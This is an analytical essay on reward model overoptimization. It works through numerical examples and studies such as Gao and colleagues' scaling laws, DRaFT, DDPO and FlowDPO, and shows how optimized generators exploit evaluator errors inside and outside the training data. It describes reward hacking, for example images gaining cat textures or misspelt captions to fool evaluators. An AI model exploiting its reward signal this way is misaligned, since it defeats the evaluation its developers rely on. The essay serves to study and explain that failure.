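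The case of independent, heavy-tailed error is the hardest to fit into the pairing of variants with manifolds. Apart from the shape of the noise, it is Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional model, and the relationship between proxy and gold reward is the same everywhere. The selected outputs are rare, and the evaluator's training data may contain none of them, but they lie inside the support. The results on concentric spheres indicate that an output with a large error need not look unusual in any other way. Even so, the gold reward can end up back at its starting value. A regressional effect inside the support is mild only if the evaluator's rarest errors are small, and ordinary validation does not measure those errors.

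## What fails once outputs leave the evaluator's training data?

Suppose that each output has a single feature x and that its gold reward is

x − x²/10.

The labelled outputs are spread evenly over x from 0 to 1. Fitting a straight line to them by least squares gives an evaluator whose score is 0.9x + 0.017, to three decimal places. Within the labelled range, its error never exceeds 0.017, and it explains 99.9% of the variation in gold reward. But the score rises with x everywhere, so an optimizer that is free to choose x will keep increasing it.

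| x | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.48 | −0.01 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 2.72 | 2.10 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 4.52 | 2.50 | 2.02 |
| 10 | 9.02 | 0.00 | 9.02 |
| 20 | 18.02 | −20.00 | 38.02 |

When outputs first leave the training data, the gold reward keeps rising, from 0.90 at the edge of the labelled range (x = 1) to 2.50 at x = 5. A developer who forbade every x above 1 would therefore give up most of the possible improvement. Beyond x = 5, the gold reward falls as the evaluator's score rises.

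### Two ways for the relationship to break

This example illustrates model insufficiency, the first of Manheim and Garrabrant's two forms of extremal Goodhart. The gold reward follows one formula everywhere, but the evaluator lacks the formula's quadratic term, which hardly matters between 0 and 1. An evaluator that included this term and was fitted to exact labels would recover the gold reward perfectly.

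Noisy labels can make an evaluator inaccurate outside its training data even when its formula has the right form. If the developer fits a quadratic to 1,000 labels whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the prediction's standard error is about 0.01 at x = 1 but about 3.8 at x = 10, because the error caused by a slightly wrong quadratic coefficient grows with x². The predictions are right on average over many possible training sets, but a developer has only one, and the evaluator fitted to it could easily overrate x = 10 by several points.

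For a change in regime, suppose instead that the gold reward equals x up to x = 3 and x − 20 above that. For example, x might be the length of an answer on a website that cuts off long answers before their conclusion. A line fitted between 0 and 1 now has no error in that range, so neither more labels from the range nor a more flexible evaluator would reveal the drop, which appears only in labels from above 3. Model insufficiency, by contrast, causes small errors within the labelled range that a developer with enough labels could detect. In the first example, the straight line slightly overrates outputs near both ends of the range and underrates those in the middle.

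Demski and Garrabrant consider extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because it involves a sharp change in behaviour. That description fits a change in regime better than model insufficiency, since the table shows no sharp change.

### Features the evaluator omits

An evaluator can also be too simple because it omits something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that a person values. Utility, which corresponds to the gold reward, increases with every attribute. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually requires lowering another, and each attribute has a minimum. The proxy increases with every attribute it includes, but it leaves out at least one.

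"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum. Otherwise the optimizer could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to increase an included one, and raise the proxy further.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with 1 point each of revenue and engagement and 7 points each of diversity and well-being, for a utility of 16. If the optimizer shifts resources evenly towards the two measured attributes, utility rises to 20, when all four stand at 5. It then falls to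 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.07 and the other two are at zero. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

The loss can be arbitrarily large if the omitted attributes can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when, for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. The damage comes from trade-offs that get worse as the optimizer pushes them further. If instead utility is the sum of two attributes and the resource limit also applies to their sum, the condition fails, and the optimizer can keep moving points from one attribute to the other forever without reducing utility.

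Omission resembles model insufficiency if diversity and well-being barely varied in the evaluator's training data, just as x² barely mattered between 0 and 1. But omission can also cause failures on familiar outputs. If the labelled examples include feeds with little diversity but the evaluator has no input that records diversity, it can only learn the average utility of feeds with a given revenue and engagement, so it will overrate the least diverse of them. The exploitation is then on-manifold, because the optimized feed looks like many feeds in the training data.

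### Measuring the rise and fall

In a 2022 experiment, Gao and colleagues used a large gold model to label the training data for smaller evaluators, then measured how far an optimizer could go before the gold reward began to fall. The gold model always marked the response with the higher gold reward as better. The generator was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model first trained on human demonstrations. Gao and colleagues optimized against each evaluator with best-of-n and with PPO, in most cases without a KL penalty. They shifted the rewards so that the base generator averaged zero and scaled the gold reward to a variance of one.

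With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base generator, two formulas described the average gold reward R:

best-of-n: R = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the evaluator. For example, β shrinks as the evaluator gets larger. Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different shapes on their data rather than deriving them from theory. They chose the best-of-n formula when they had results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the gold reward up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails near the start of training.

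Setting the derivative of the gold reward to zero gives its peak. Under best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward equals α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β) as the maximum score.) Under reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold reward equals βd.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when the divergence is 6.25 nats, which corresponds to n of about 1,400. At n = 60,000 it is still 1.16. It returns to the base generator's average at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion draws. Under the formula, the reward keeps falling without limit past that point. The actual reward can't, because as n grows, best-of-n settles on the highest-scoring text that the generator can write, and that text has a finite gold reward.

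Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward. A larger, 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from optimization because it started with a higher gold reward, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller generator's.

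The averages hide a lot of variation. The paper lists the answers that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using an evaluator with 12 million parameters. With n = 10, the winner was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with the evaluator and 0.48 with the gold model. With n between 100 and 1,000, it was a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 with the evaluator and −0.34 with the gold model. With n = 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, which scored 0.95 and 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole sentence above the sponge, which shows that it is only a stand-in for human judgement. The tornado sentence is a bad answer, but it is grammatical and came from the same generator as the training data.

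### What α and β can tell us

Gao and colleagues linked the constants α and β to the Goodhart variants. They start from the shrinkage model, in which the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise. Shifting a normal distribution with variance σ² up by m produces a KL divergence of m²/(2σ²) nats. Since d is the square root of that divergence, m = √2 · σ · d, and both rewards rise linearly with d. If the gold reward has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.25, each unit of d raises the proxy by 1.58 points and the gold reward by 1.26. Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between the proxy's slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart. Since shrinkage alone cannot make the gold reward fall, they expect extremal Goodhart to account for most of β.

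Their proof assumes that the gold reward is normally distributed and independent of the error, and that the error is either normal or confined to a very small range. The conclusion that the gold reward cannot fall needs less than this. If the error Z is normal and independent of the gold reward X, and U is their sum, then

slope of E[X | U = u] = Var(X | U = u) / Var(Z).

Because a variance is never negative, the expected gold reward never falls as the score rises, whatever the gold reward's distribution. The decline in the 2022 experiment therefore rules out errors that are normal and independent. It does not establish extremal Goodhart, because errors that are heavy-tailed or depend on quality can also produce a decline, as the cases El-Mhamdi and Hoang analysed illustrate. Gao and colleagues acknowledge noise that violates their assumptions as an alternative explanation.

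β also measures any bend in the curve, including one that stops short of a decline. According to the formula for the slope, the curve flattens if high-scoring outputs differ less in gold reward than ordinary ones do. This happens when the gold reward has a shorter upper tail than a normal distribution. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* plots the gold rewards of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts, and all four distributions lean that way, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. The gold model there is a different one, but if the 2022 rewards had a similar shape, shrinkage contributed to β.

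The straight-line evaluator also shows why α is hard to interpret. Its gold reward, x(1 − x/10), matches the best-of-n formula with x in place of d, α = 1 and β = 0.1. The example contains no noise, so regressional Goodhart should be zero. But subtracting α from the proxy's slope of 0.9 gives −0.1, because the missing quadratic term tilts the fitted line even inside the training range. An extremal mechanism therefore affects both constants. In the actual experiment, the proxy's slope is also uncertain, because Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

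An early reader of the paper doubted that Goodhart effects would separate so neatly. One of its authors replied that at least the part of regressional Goodhart that meets the proof's assumptions can be separated cleanly, but agreed that the rest is blurry. That seems right. The constants summarize the curve's shape well, but we cannot infer its causes from them without further evidence about the errors.

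### Later experiments

The rise and fall has since appeared in methods that train the generator directly on preference pairs, without a separate evaluator. Instead, the generator implicitly scores a response based on how much more probable that response has become since training began. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used three such algorithms, with seven strengths of KL penalty, to train models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. Their gold reward was the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

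This share rose and then fell as the divergence grew. With weak penalties, it often peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the shape Gao and colleagues had found for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the 2022 formula, so the results do not favour either of these two.

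Rafailov and colleagues also found signs of model insufficiency. Response length explained much more of the implicit score in the smallest model than in the larger ones. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity, or little room to move away from its starting point, extrapolates more strongly from simple features such as length.

Their theoretical argument describes a failure that fits neither of the two extremal mechanisms. Suppose the data contain one preference for response A over B and another for B over A, while a third response, C, never appears. The training loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally probable. A generator that splits its answers evenly between A and B achieves this, and so does one that almost always answers C. The data do not determine the probability of C, even though the model is flexible enough and the world hasn't changed. In a small simulation with a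 single preference pair, all three algorithms moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

In 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeated the best-of-n experiment on a larger scale. It trained evaluators with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each evaluator, it recorded the peak gold reward, which is the highest average over 128 new prompts at any n up to 8,192. The peak grew roughly as √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional to √log M, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. For the smallest evaluator, √log M fit the peaks with an R² of 0.992, but log M reached 0.990, so the exact form remains uncertain.

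The theory behind that law assigns each response an independent, normally distributed gold reward, so comparisons give no information about responses they do not include. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the best of these can exceed the average by only about σ√(2 log 2M), where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward. The limit is lower still for a prompt that only some of the responses suit. A generator that produces unlabelled responses gets an average gold reward on them. The theory thus explains why limited data cap the improvement, but a decline below the base generator's average requires a further cause, such as an evaluator that wrongly extends a pattern from the labelled responses to others.

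In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied evaluators that read two short stories and write a verdict on which is better. Some evaluators gave only the verdict, while others wrote their reasoning first. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes provided the gold ratings, which are Elo scores based on wins in pairwise comparisons. In eight matched pairs of training runs, the generator's gold rating ended an average of 60 points below its peak with verdict-only evaluators and 130 points below with reasoning evaluators.

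The reasoning evaluators were more accurate on pairs of human stories, yet they led to lower peaks in seven of the eight pairs. The two kinds of evaluator were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. Still, the result fits the straight-line example, in which accuracy on familiar outputs is a poor guide to what happens later. With reasoning evaluators, larger generators also peaked earlier. The generator with 8 billion parameters peaked around step 130, the one with 4 billion around step 320, and smaller ones near the end of the recorded training. In the 2022 experiment, the larger generator peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one and moved away from its starting point more slowly, so it did not peak earlier. The two studies used different training algorithms and evaluators, which may explain the difference.

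Outputs that leave the evaluator's training data may also leave the gold model's. Raychev and colleagues point to this problem, which affects every experiment with a learned gold reward. Their judge agreed with the Reddit votes on 79% of the human stories, but nobody knows how reliable it is on stories written by an optimized generator. In one run, 94% of the stories at the gold peak began with the same line. When a different language model compared stories from verdict-only and reasoning runs, it preferred the verdict-only story in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

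Neither of the 2026 studies fits the 2022 formulas, so they support the rise and fall but not the interpretation of α and β.

### Extreme scores inside the support

None of these experiments checked directly whether the outputs that caused the decline were unlike the evaluator's training data. An example from Garrabrant's 2017 introduction of the variants shows that they need not be. In it, the proxy reward U and the gold reward V are correlated and normally distributed, but only points inside a circle around the origin are possible. An optimizer draws k of these points and keeps the one with the highest U.

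For example, if the correlation is 0.8, the standard deviations are 1 and the circle has a radius of 4, the circle removes only about 0.3% of the points.

| Proxy reward | Expected gold reward without the circle | Expected gold reward inside the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 2.9 | 2.32 | 2.08 |
| 3.5 | 2.80 | 1.67 |
| 3.9 | 3.12 | 0.75 |
| 4.0 | 3.20 | 0.00 |

Without the circle, the gold reward keeps rising and the only effect is regressional. With it, the gold reward peaks near a score of 2.9 and then falls, because no point combines a very high proxy score with a high gold reward. Garrabrant classified this as extremal Goodhart, since the correlation among ordinary points no longer holds among extreme ones. Every point the optimizer can select is still inside the support, so the failure is extremal because the outputs are rare, not because they leave the manifold. About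 one draw in 200,000 scores above 3.5, and about one in two billion above 3.9. A training set of ordinary size would probably contain no such points, though the distribution it came from can produce them.

### Ordinary scores outside the manifold

We can construct the reverse case by adding a second feature w to the straight-line example, so that the gold reward becomes x − x²/10 − w². In an image generator, w might be the strength of a texture that never occurs in photographs. If w is zero in all the labelled outputs, the evaluator can't learn from them how w affects the gold reward. Suppose an update raises x from 0.5 to 0.6 and, as a side effect, raises w from 0 to 2. The proxy reward rises from 0.47 to 0.56, well within the range of scores in the training data, while the gold reward drops from 0.48 to −3.44.

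This output is far off the manifold, but its score is ordinary, so a developer who watches only for extreme scores would miss it. It also fits the extremal variant poorly. In discussing his classification, Garrabrant counted a mismatch with the training data as Goodhart's law only if optimization made the proxy large and the large proxy caused the mismatch. Here, the direction of the update caused the mismatch. Best-of-n could produce such an output only if the base generator already did so occasionally, but a method that changes the generator's parameters can move w at every step without lowering the score.

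## How do evaluator gradients change where outputs land?

An output can fall outside the evaluator's training data and still get an ordinary score, as the image with the unnatural texture did. How readily an optimizer produces such outputs depends partly on what information the evaluator gives it. Best-of-n and policy-gradient methods use only the scores of outputs the generator has produced. A pathwise gradient also gives the optimizer the slope of the score in every direction around each output, including directions in which no output has varied.

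### Scores and slopes

A policy-gradient method moves the generator's parameters θ in the direction given by

the average of r(y) · ∇θ log π(y), over outputs y drawn from the current generator.

Here r(y) is the proxy reward, and ∇θ log π(y) is the change in parameters that raises the probability of y fastest. Each output shifts the parameters in the direction that makes it more likely, and outputs with higher scores shift them further. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) applies this rule to diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove some of it at each of about 50 steps to produce an image. Its method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), needs only a reward number for each finished image, so the reward can be as opaque as the size of a compressed file.

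Unlike best-of-n, a policy gradient can move outputs far from those of the starting model. Each new batch comes from the updated generator, so a rare trait can become typical, and more extreme versions of it then appear. Training can only start if outputs differ in score. The base model in the DDPO experiments never produced "a dolphin riding a bike", and Black and colleagues expect that training on this prompt alone would have helped little. The images improved because training on other prompts carried over.

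A pathwise gradient uses the chain rule instead:

∇θ r = Jᵀ · ∇y r,

where J contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. For a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, ∇y r has 786,432 entries, one for each pixel value.

A pathwise gradient needs far fewer scored outputs than a policy gradient, as a simple model shows. Suppose outputs scatter around their average by the same small amount in each of D directions, the evaluator is linear in that neighbourhood, and the optimizer subtracts the average score before each update. A policy gradient then estimates the slope correctly on average, but with N scored outputs its expected squared error is (D + 1)/N times the squared length of the slope. If D is 786,432, the error shrinks to the size of the slope only after nearly 800,000 scored images. A pathwise gradient obtains the exact slope from one image. The gap is smaller for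 real generators, because their outputs vary mainly in far fewer directions and errors partly cancel over many updates, but it remains large. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) reports that its pathwise method, DRaFT, maximized an aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than the policy-gradient method DDPO.

The same calculation shows why a policy gradient isn't inherently safe. On average, it points in the same direction as the pathwise gradient, so it will eventually follow the same slopes wherever its samples vary enough to reveal them.

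Evaluator gradients help less if the developer leaves the generator's parameters unchanged. Universal guidance, for example, uses the evaluator's gradient to steer each image as it forms. In a comparison by Black and colleagues on the prompt "wolf", it raised the average aesthetic score from 5.95 to 6.14, while DDPO, which trains the generator using scores without gradients, reached 6.63. Guidance also applies the evaluator to images unlike its training data before any exploitation occurs. Clark and colleagues point out that a half-finished image is noisy and the generator's early guess at the finished image is blurry, whereas most evaluators were trained on clean images. DRaFT avoids this problem by scoring only finished images.

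### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that each output has two features, x₁ and x₂, and that all the labelled outputs and all the base generator's outputs lie on the line x₂ = 0. The gold reward is

x₁ − 5x₂²,

and the evaluator's score is

x₁ + 0.5x₂.

On the line, both equal x₁, so the evaluator makes no errors there. The 0.5 is left over from the evaluator's random initial weights. Training changes each weight in proportion to the prediction error times that weight's feature. Since x₂ is zero in every training example, the weight on x₂ never changes. More labels from the line would not change the 0.5, and a validation set from the line would not reveal it.

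Best-of-n does no harm here. It returns the drawn output with the highest x₁, which is also the one with the highest gold reward.

The evaluator's gradient is (1, 0.5), so a pathwise step scaled by t moves an output from (x₁, 0) to (x₁ + t, 0.5t). The proxy reward rises by t + 0.25t = 1.25t. The gold reward changes by t − 5(0.5t)² = t − 1.25t².

| t | x₂ after the move | Change in proxy reward | Change in gold reward |
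|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.50 | −3.00 |

The gold reward peaks at t = 0.4, where its derivative, 1 − 2.5t, is zero. A developer who checked the gold reward after a few small steps would see an improvement, because the penalty on x₂ is quadratic and therefore small at first. At t = 2, a move along the line would have raised both rewards by 2. Compared with that move, leaving the line yields 0.5 more proxy reward and 5 less gold reward.

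This failure resembles the case Rafailov and colleagues discuss of a response that never appears in the preference data. In both cases, the labels don't determine the answer, so something other than evidence does. The failure isn't regressional, since the evaluator has no noise on the line, and, as in the texture example, it doesn't require an extreme score. The evaluator's formula isn't the main problem either, because if the developer added a term in x₂², its coefficient would also keep its initial value.

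Real generators' outputs don't lie exactly on a line. Suppose the base generator's outputs are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 in x₁ and 0.1 in x₂, while the labelled outputs still lie on the line. Best-of-n selection moves each feature in proportion to the evaluator's slope multiplied by the generator's variance in that feature. For every unit it gains in x₁, it therefore moves x₂ by only 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, whereas a pathwise step moves x₂ by 0.5. With n = 1,000, the selected output is on average 3.24 higher in x₁ and 0.016 higher in x₂, and the shift in x₂ lowers gold reward by about 0.001 points.

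A policy gradient falls between the two. If the generator's parameters set the average of each feature and leave the scatter fixed, the average update points in the direction (1, 0.5), as the pathwise gradient does. But the x₂ part is hard to detect in a small batch. The signal in x₁ is as large as its sampling error after about two scored outputs, while the signal in x₂ takes about 400, or about 40,000 if the scatter in x₂ is 0.01 instead of 0.1. On a thin manifold, the policy gradient therefore takes longer to detect a leftover slope, but it can still detect it.

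### The normal-component theorem

Han and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for a training step to move an output off the manifold. They define the manifold M as the set of outputs that the base generator can produce, and assume that it is a smooth surface, meaning that functions with two continuous derivatives can describe it locally. Let F(θ) be the generator's output for a fixed noise input, and assume that F is differentiable at the base generator's parameters θ₀. A gradient step of size α on a loss L changes the parameters to θ₀ − α∇L and, to first order, moves the output by −α · J∇L, where J is the Jacobian of F at θ₀. If this movement has a nonzero component normal to M, there is some α₀ > 0 such that the output is outside M for every step size between 0 and α₀.

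The proof relies on the fact that a smooth surface is nearly flat close up. On a circle of radius 1, a point 0.1 from the point of contact is only about 0.005 from the tangent line. In general, two points of M a short distance h apart differ in the normal direction by at most a constant times h². But the training step moves the output in the normal direction by an amount proportional to α. When α is small enough, this is more than the α²-sized displacement possible on M, so the output must be off M.

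The steps must be small because a large step can return to a curved surface. For example, a step of length 2 through the centre of the unit circle lands on the opposite side. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a step of length h exactly along the tangent also leaves the circle, though only by about h²/2.

In the two-dimensional example, the pathwise step has a normal component of 0.5t, so the output is off the line for every positive t. Yet the gold reward stays above its starting value until t = 0.8. The theorem shows that the output leaves the manifold, but not how far it goes or how leaving affects quality.

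For a pathwise gradient, the loss is the negative of the score, and the output moves by approximately

α · J Jᵀ · ∇y r.

The evaluator's slope therefore affects the output only through the generator's parameters. A steep slope off the manifold has no effect if no parameter change can move the output in that direction. An evaluator with no slope off the manifold can still cause drift if the parameter changes that raise the score along the manifold also move the output off it. The unnatural texture in the earlier example arose in this second way.

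M consists of the base generator's outputs, so an output can leave M without leaving the evaluator's training data. DDPO's experiment with the LAION aesthetic predictor shows how much the two can differ. The predictor was trained on 176,000 images rated by people, and the highest-rated ones were mostly artwork. Optimization shifted the generator's animal pictures from naturalistic images, its typical output for these prompts, towards artistic drawings, which are closer to the training images that people had rated highly. If the drawings are worse than their scores suggest, the exploitation is probably on-manifold.

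Han and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of reward. A manifold-unaware reward measures only one property of an image. For example, a score based on optical character recognition (OCR) measures whether the text in the image is correct. Drift under such a reward is easy to notice because the picture around the text deteriorates. A manifold-aware reward, such as the human-preference model PickScore, scores the whole image. They argue that drift can still occur under this kind of reward and even raise the score, but is hard to notice because the images still look good.

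The two-dimensional example suggests these categories leave out an important case. A score of x₁ alone is unaware of the manifold, and a score of x₁ − 5x₂² is fully aware of it. The evaluator's actual score, x₁ + 0.5x₂, responds to movement off the line but rewards it when x₂ is positive. A preference model that takes the whole image as input can have the same fault, because the labels may not have taught it how to judge every feature it has access to.

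The theorem holds for any differentiable loss, so drift doesn't require evaluator gradients. In their experiments, Han and colleagues trained generators directly on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected images. They attribute the drift to the part of the loss that rewards the generator for reconstructing the rejected image badly, which pushes outputs away from that image without specifying where they should go. In one test of the method, called FlowDPO, the true outputs formed a curved surface in three dimensions with two preferred regions. With the weakest tie to the base generator, 92% of 10,000 outputs lay above or below a preferred region, but none were within 0.15 of the surface. With a tie 100 times as strong, 88% were on the surface, but only 43% were in a preferred region.

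### Why the cheap directions point off the manifold

A single leftover slope of 0.5 is a modest fault, but images have many thousands of directions that the labels do not constrain, and small slopes in those directions add up. Suppose the evaluator has a slope of 1 along the manifold and a slope of 0.05 in each of 10,000 directions off it. The combined slope off the manifold is 0.05 × √10,000 = 5. If an optimizer can move an output only a fixed distance, it then gets 25/26, or 96%, of its score gain from the directions off the manifold.

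Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) measured this effect in image classifiers in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. Small changes to the code move the reconstructed image along the manifold, and directions perpendicular to these movements count as off-manifold. They then searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter the classifier's answer. One search allowed any change, one allowed only changes along the manifold, and one allowed only changes perpendicular to it.

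The table's two ratio columns show the total length of a change divided by the length of its part along the manifold, one for a random change and one for the free attack. The last two columns show the distance each restricted attack needed, as a multiple of the free attack's distance.

| Dataset | Dimensions of manifold and image | Ratio, random change | Ratio, free attack | Distance along manifold | Distance off manifold |
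|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 1.01 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 1.02 |

Preventing the attack from moving along the manifold hardly hindered it, while confining it to the manifold meant it needed a perturbation about four to six times as large. When Shamir and colleagues split the unrestricted attack into on-manifold and off-manifold parts, the on-manifold part accounted for only 8%, 4% and 2% of the effect on the three datasets.

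These figures are close to those of a linear function. If the classifier were linear near each image, staying on the manifold would increase the required perturbation size by a factor equal to the ratio for the free attack. The on-manifold share of the effect would be one divided by the square of that ratio, or about 7%, 3% and 3%. The network's slope lies mostly in off-manifold directions, which is enough to explain why the free attack leaves the manifold without assuming any special fault in the network.

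The reason most of the slope is perpendicular to the manifold is less certain. According to Shamir and colleagues, networks actively develop steep slopes in this direction. Training tests a classifier only on images near the manifold, so it leaves the remaining directions unconstrained. The boundary between two classes first moves close to the manifold, then forms dimples that put each training image on the correct side. A steep perpendicular slope makes this easier because the dimples can be shallow.

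Their measurements only partly support this explanation. The attack is more nearly perpendicular to the manifold than a random change would be only on CIFAR-10. The average slope per direction is about twice as large along the manifold as off it on MNIST, about 1.2 times as large on ImageNet, and slightly smaller on CIFAR-10. Small off-manifold changes are effective mainly because there are so many off-manifold directions. This fits Xiao and colleagues' result that, with the number of directions equal, an attack confined to the 500 directions of most variation did more damage than one confined to the 500 of least variation.

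These experiments only roughly approximate the manifold. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the autoencoders covered only two classes. The reported average distance between an ImageNet image and its reconstruction is 38.8, but the on-manifold attack moved images by only 0.85, so the experiment depends on the autoencoder getting the manifold's directions right even where it gets the position wrong. The experiments also tested classifiers, which have a decision boundary, whereas a reward model has a continuous score. The dimple explanation may therefore not apply to reward models, but the argument from the number of directions does.

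The on-manifold part of an attack tended to change the image in a meaningful way, for example by painting the grass around an aeroplane blue so that the scene resembled a ship at sea. The off-manifold part looked like faint noise. This difference is relevant to whether people would notice the exploitation.

### Failures in image generators

DRaFT applies a pathwise gradient to all or part of the denoising process. Clark and colleagues used it to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the names of 45 common animals, with the LAION aesthetic predictor as the evaluator. The images improved at first, but the generator eventually collapsed to very similar images with high scores.

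They interpret this collapse as a sign that the reward is deficient. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) instead attributes it to the objective of maximizing the average score. Any chance of producing an image that scores below the maximum lowers the average, so the optimal generator produces only top-scoring images, even if the evaluator is perfect. The aesthetic predictor also ignores the prompt, so producing the same top-scoring image for every prompt would be optimal. This argument is sound for an unrestricted generator, so lost variety alone is not evidence of evaluator error. Variety is a property of a set of images, which a score for single images cannot express.

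Another DRaFT experiment shows evaluator error more clearly. Clark and colleagues gave the generator prompts such as "mouse" and rewarded it when an ImageNet classifier labelled the result a cat. The generator kept the mouse's shape largely unchanged and added cat-like textures. The classifier relied on texture, which usually works for photographs because animals with a cat's fur are usually cats. The optimized images are off-manifold in the sense introduced for text, because they combine familiar features, a mouse's shape and a cat's texture, in a way that the classifier's training data almost certainly do not.

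The number of denoising steps the gradient passes through also matters. When Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) differentiated through all the steps in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, the generator collapsed within two epochs and drew the same image regardless of the prompt. Their method, AlignProp, instead picks a random number of steps from 0 to 50 for each update. They also found that the early denoising steps mainly determine what an image depicts, while the late ones determine fine detail.

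Unstable training, rather than the evaluator's errors, may have caused part of this collapse. Differentiating through a chain of steps multiplies their derivatives, so if each step stretches the gradient by 10%, 50 steps stretch it by a factor of about 117. Clark and colleagues observed this growth, and their aesthetic scores got worse when they differentiated through more than ten steps. Limiting the size of the gradient helped only somewhat. *You Only Look One Step* (2025) confirmed the growth in later experiments. Shortening the chain is not a complete remedy, though. In the same paper, a version of AlignProp that differentiates through only the last step eventually became unstable and damaged the content of the images.

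DDPO is a useful comparison because it has no access to the evaluator's gradient. Black and colleagues describe two failures. In the first, they rewarded images for being hard to compress, and the generator eventually produced high-frequency noise with no recognisable content. File size was measured exactly, so the failure did not come from a learned evaluator's error. The reward omitted the requirement that the image still show an animal, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender omitted diversity. The noise is still far from any photograph, and DDPO produced it using scores alone.

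The second failure involved a learned evaluator. The prompts asked for a certain number of animals. A vision-language model called LLaVA described each image, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. The generator learned to write something resembling the number into the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One image has "sixx ttutttas" above a group of eight turtles. Misspelt captions that contradict the picture are rare, but pictures with captions are common, so this output is much closer to natural images than the noise is.

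Evaluator gradients are therefore not necessary for off-manifold outputs, and the same optimizer can exploit a reward in very different regions of output space. The evidence that gradients make off-manifold outputs more likely comes from the argument about directions, the classifier experiments and the speed of DRaFT. A direct test would train the same generator against the same evaluator with and without evaluator gradients, stop both runs at the same proxy reward, and measure how far the images are from the evaluator's training data. DRaFT and DDPO shared a base model and the aesthetic predictor, but the published comparison measures how quickly they raised the score.

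In 2026, Han and colleagues reported measurements on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a more recent model that they trained with FlowDPO on pairs chosen for correct text. They generated images at two values of the guidance weight, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. GenEval checks whether the requested objects are present, and HPSv3 predicts human preference.

| Guidance weight and model | OCR | GenEval | HPSv3 |
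|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5, base generator | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 |
| 4.5, after FlowDPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 |
| 2.0, base generator | 0.36 | 0.53 | 5.38 |
| 2.0, after FlowDPO | 0.93 | 0.49 | 7.18 |

At a weight of 4.5, the text improves and the pictures get worse, as expected. At 2.0, the predicted human preference and the OCR score both rise, while only GenEval falls, and only slightly. The paper reports losses at both weights because it compares everything with the base generator at 4.5, the base generator's better setting. That comparison is reasonable for a user who can choose the weight, but it combines the effect of training with the effect of the weight. The results support the claim that optimizing text can damage the rest of the image under some conditions. They don't isolate the effect of evaluator gradients, because FlowDPO uses none.

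### Actors and critics

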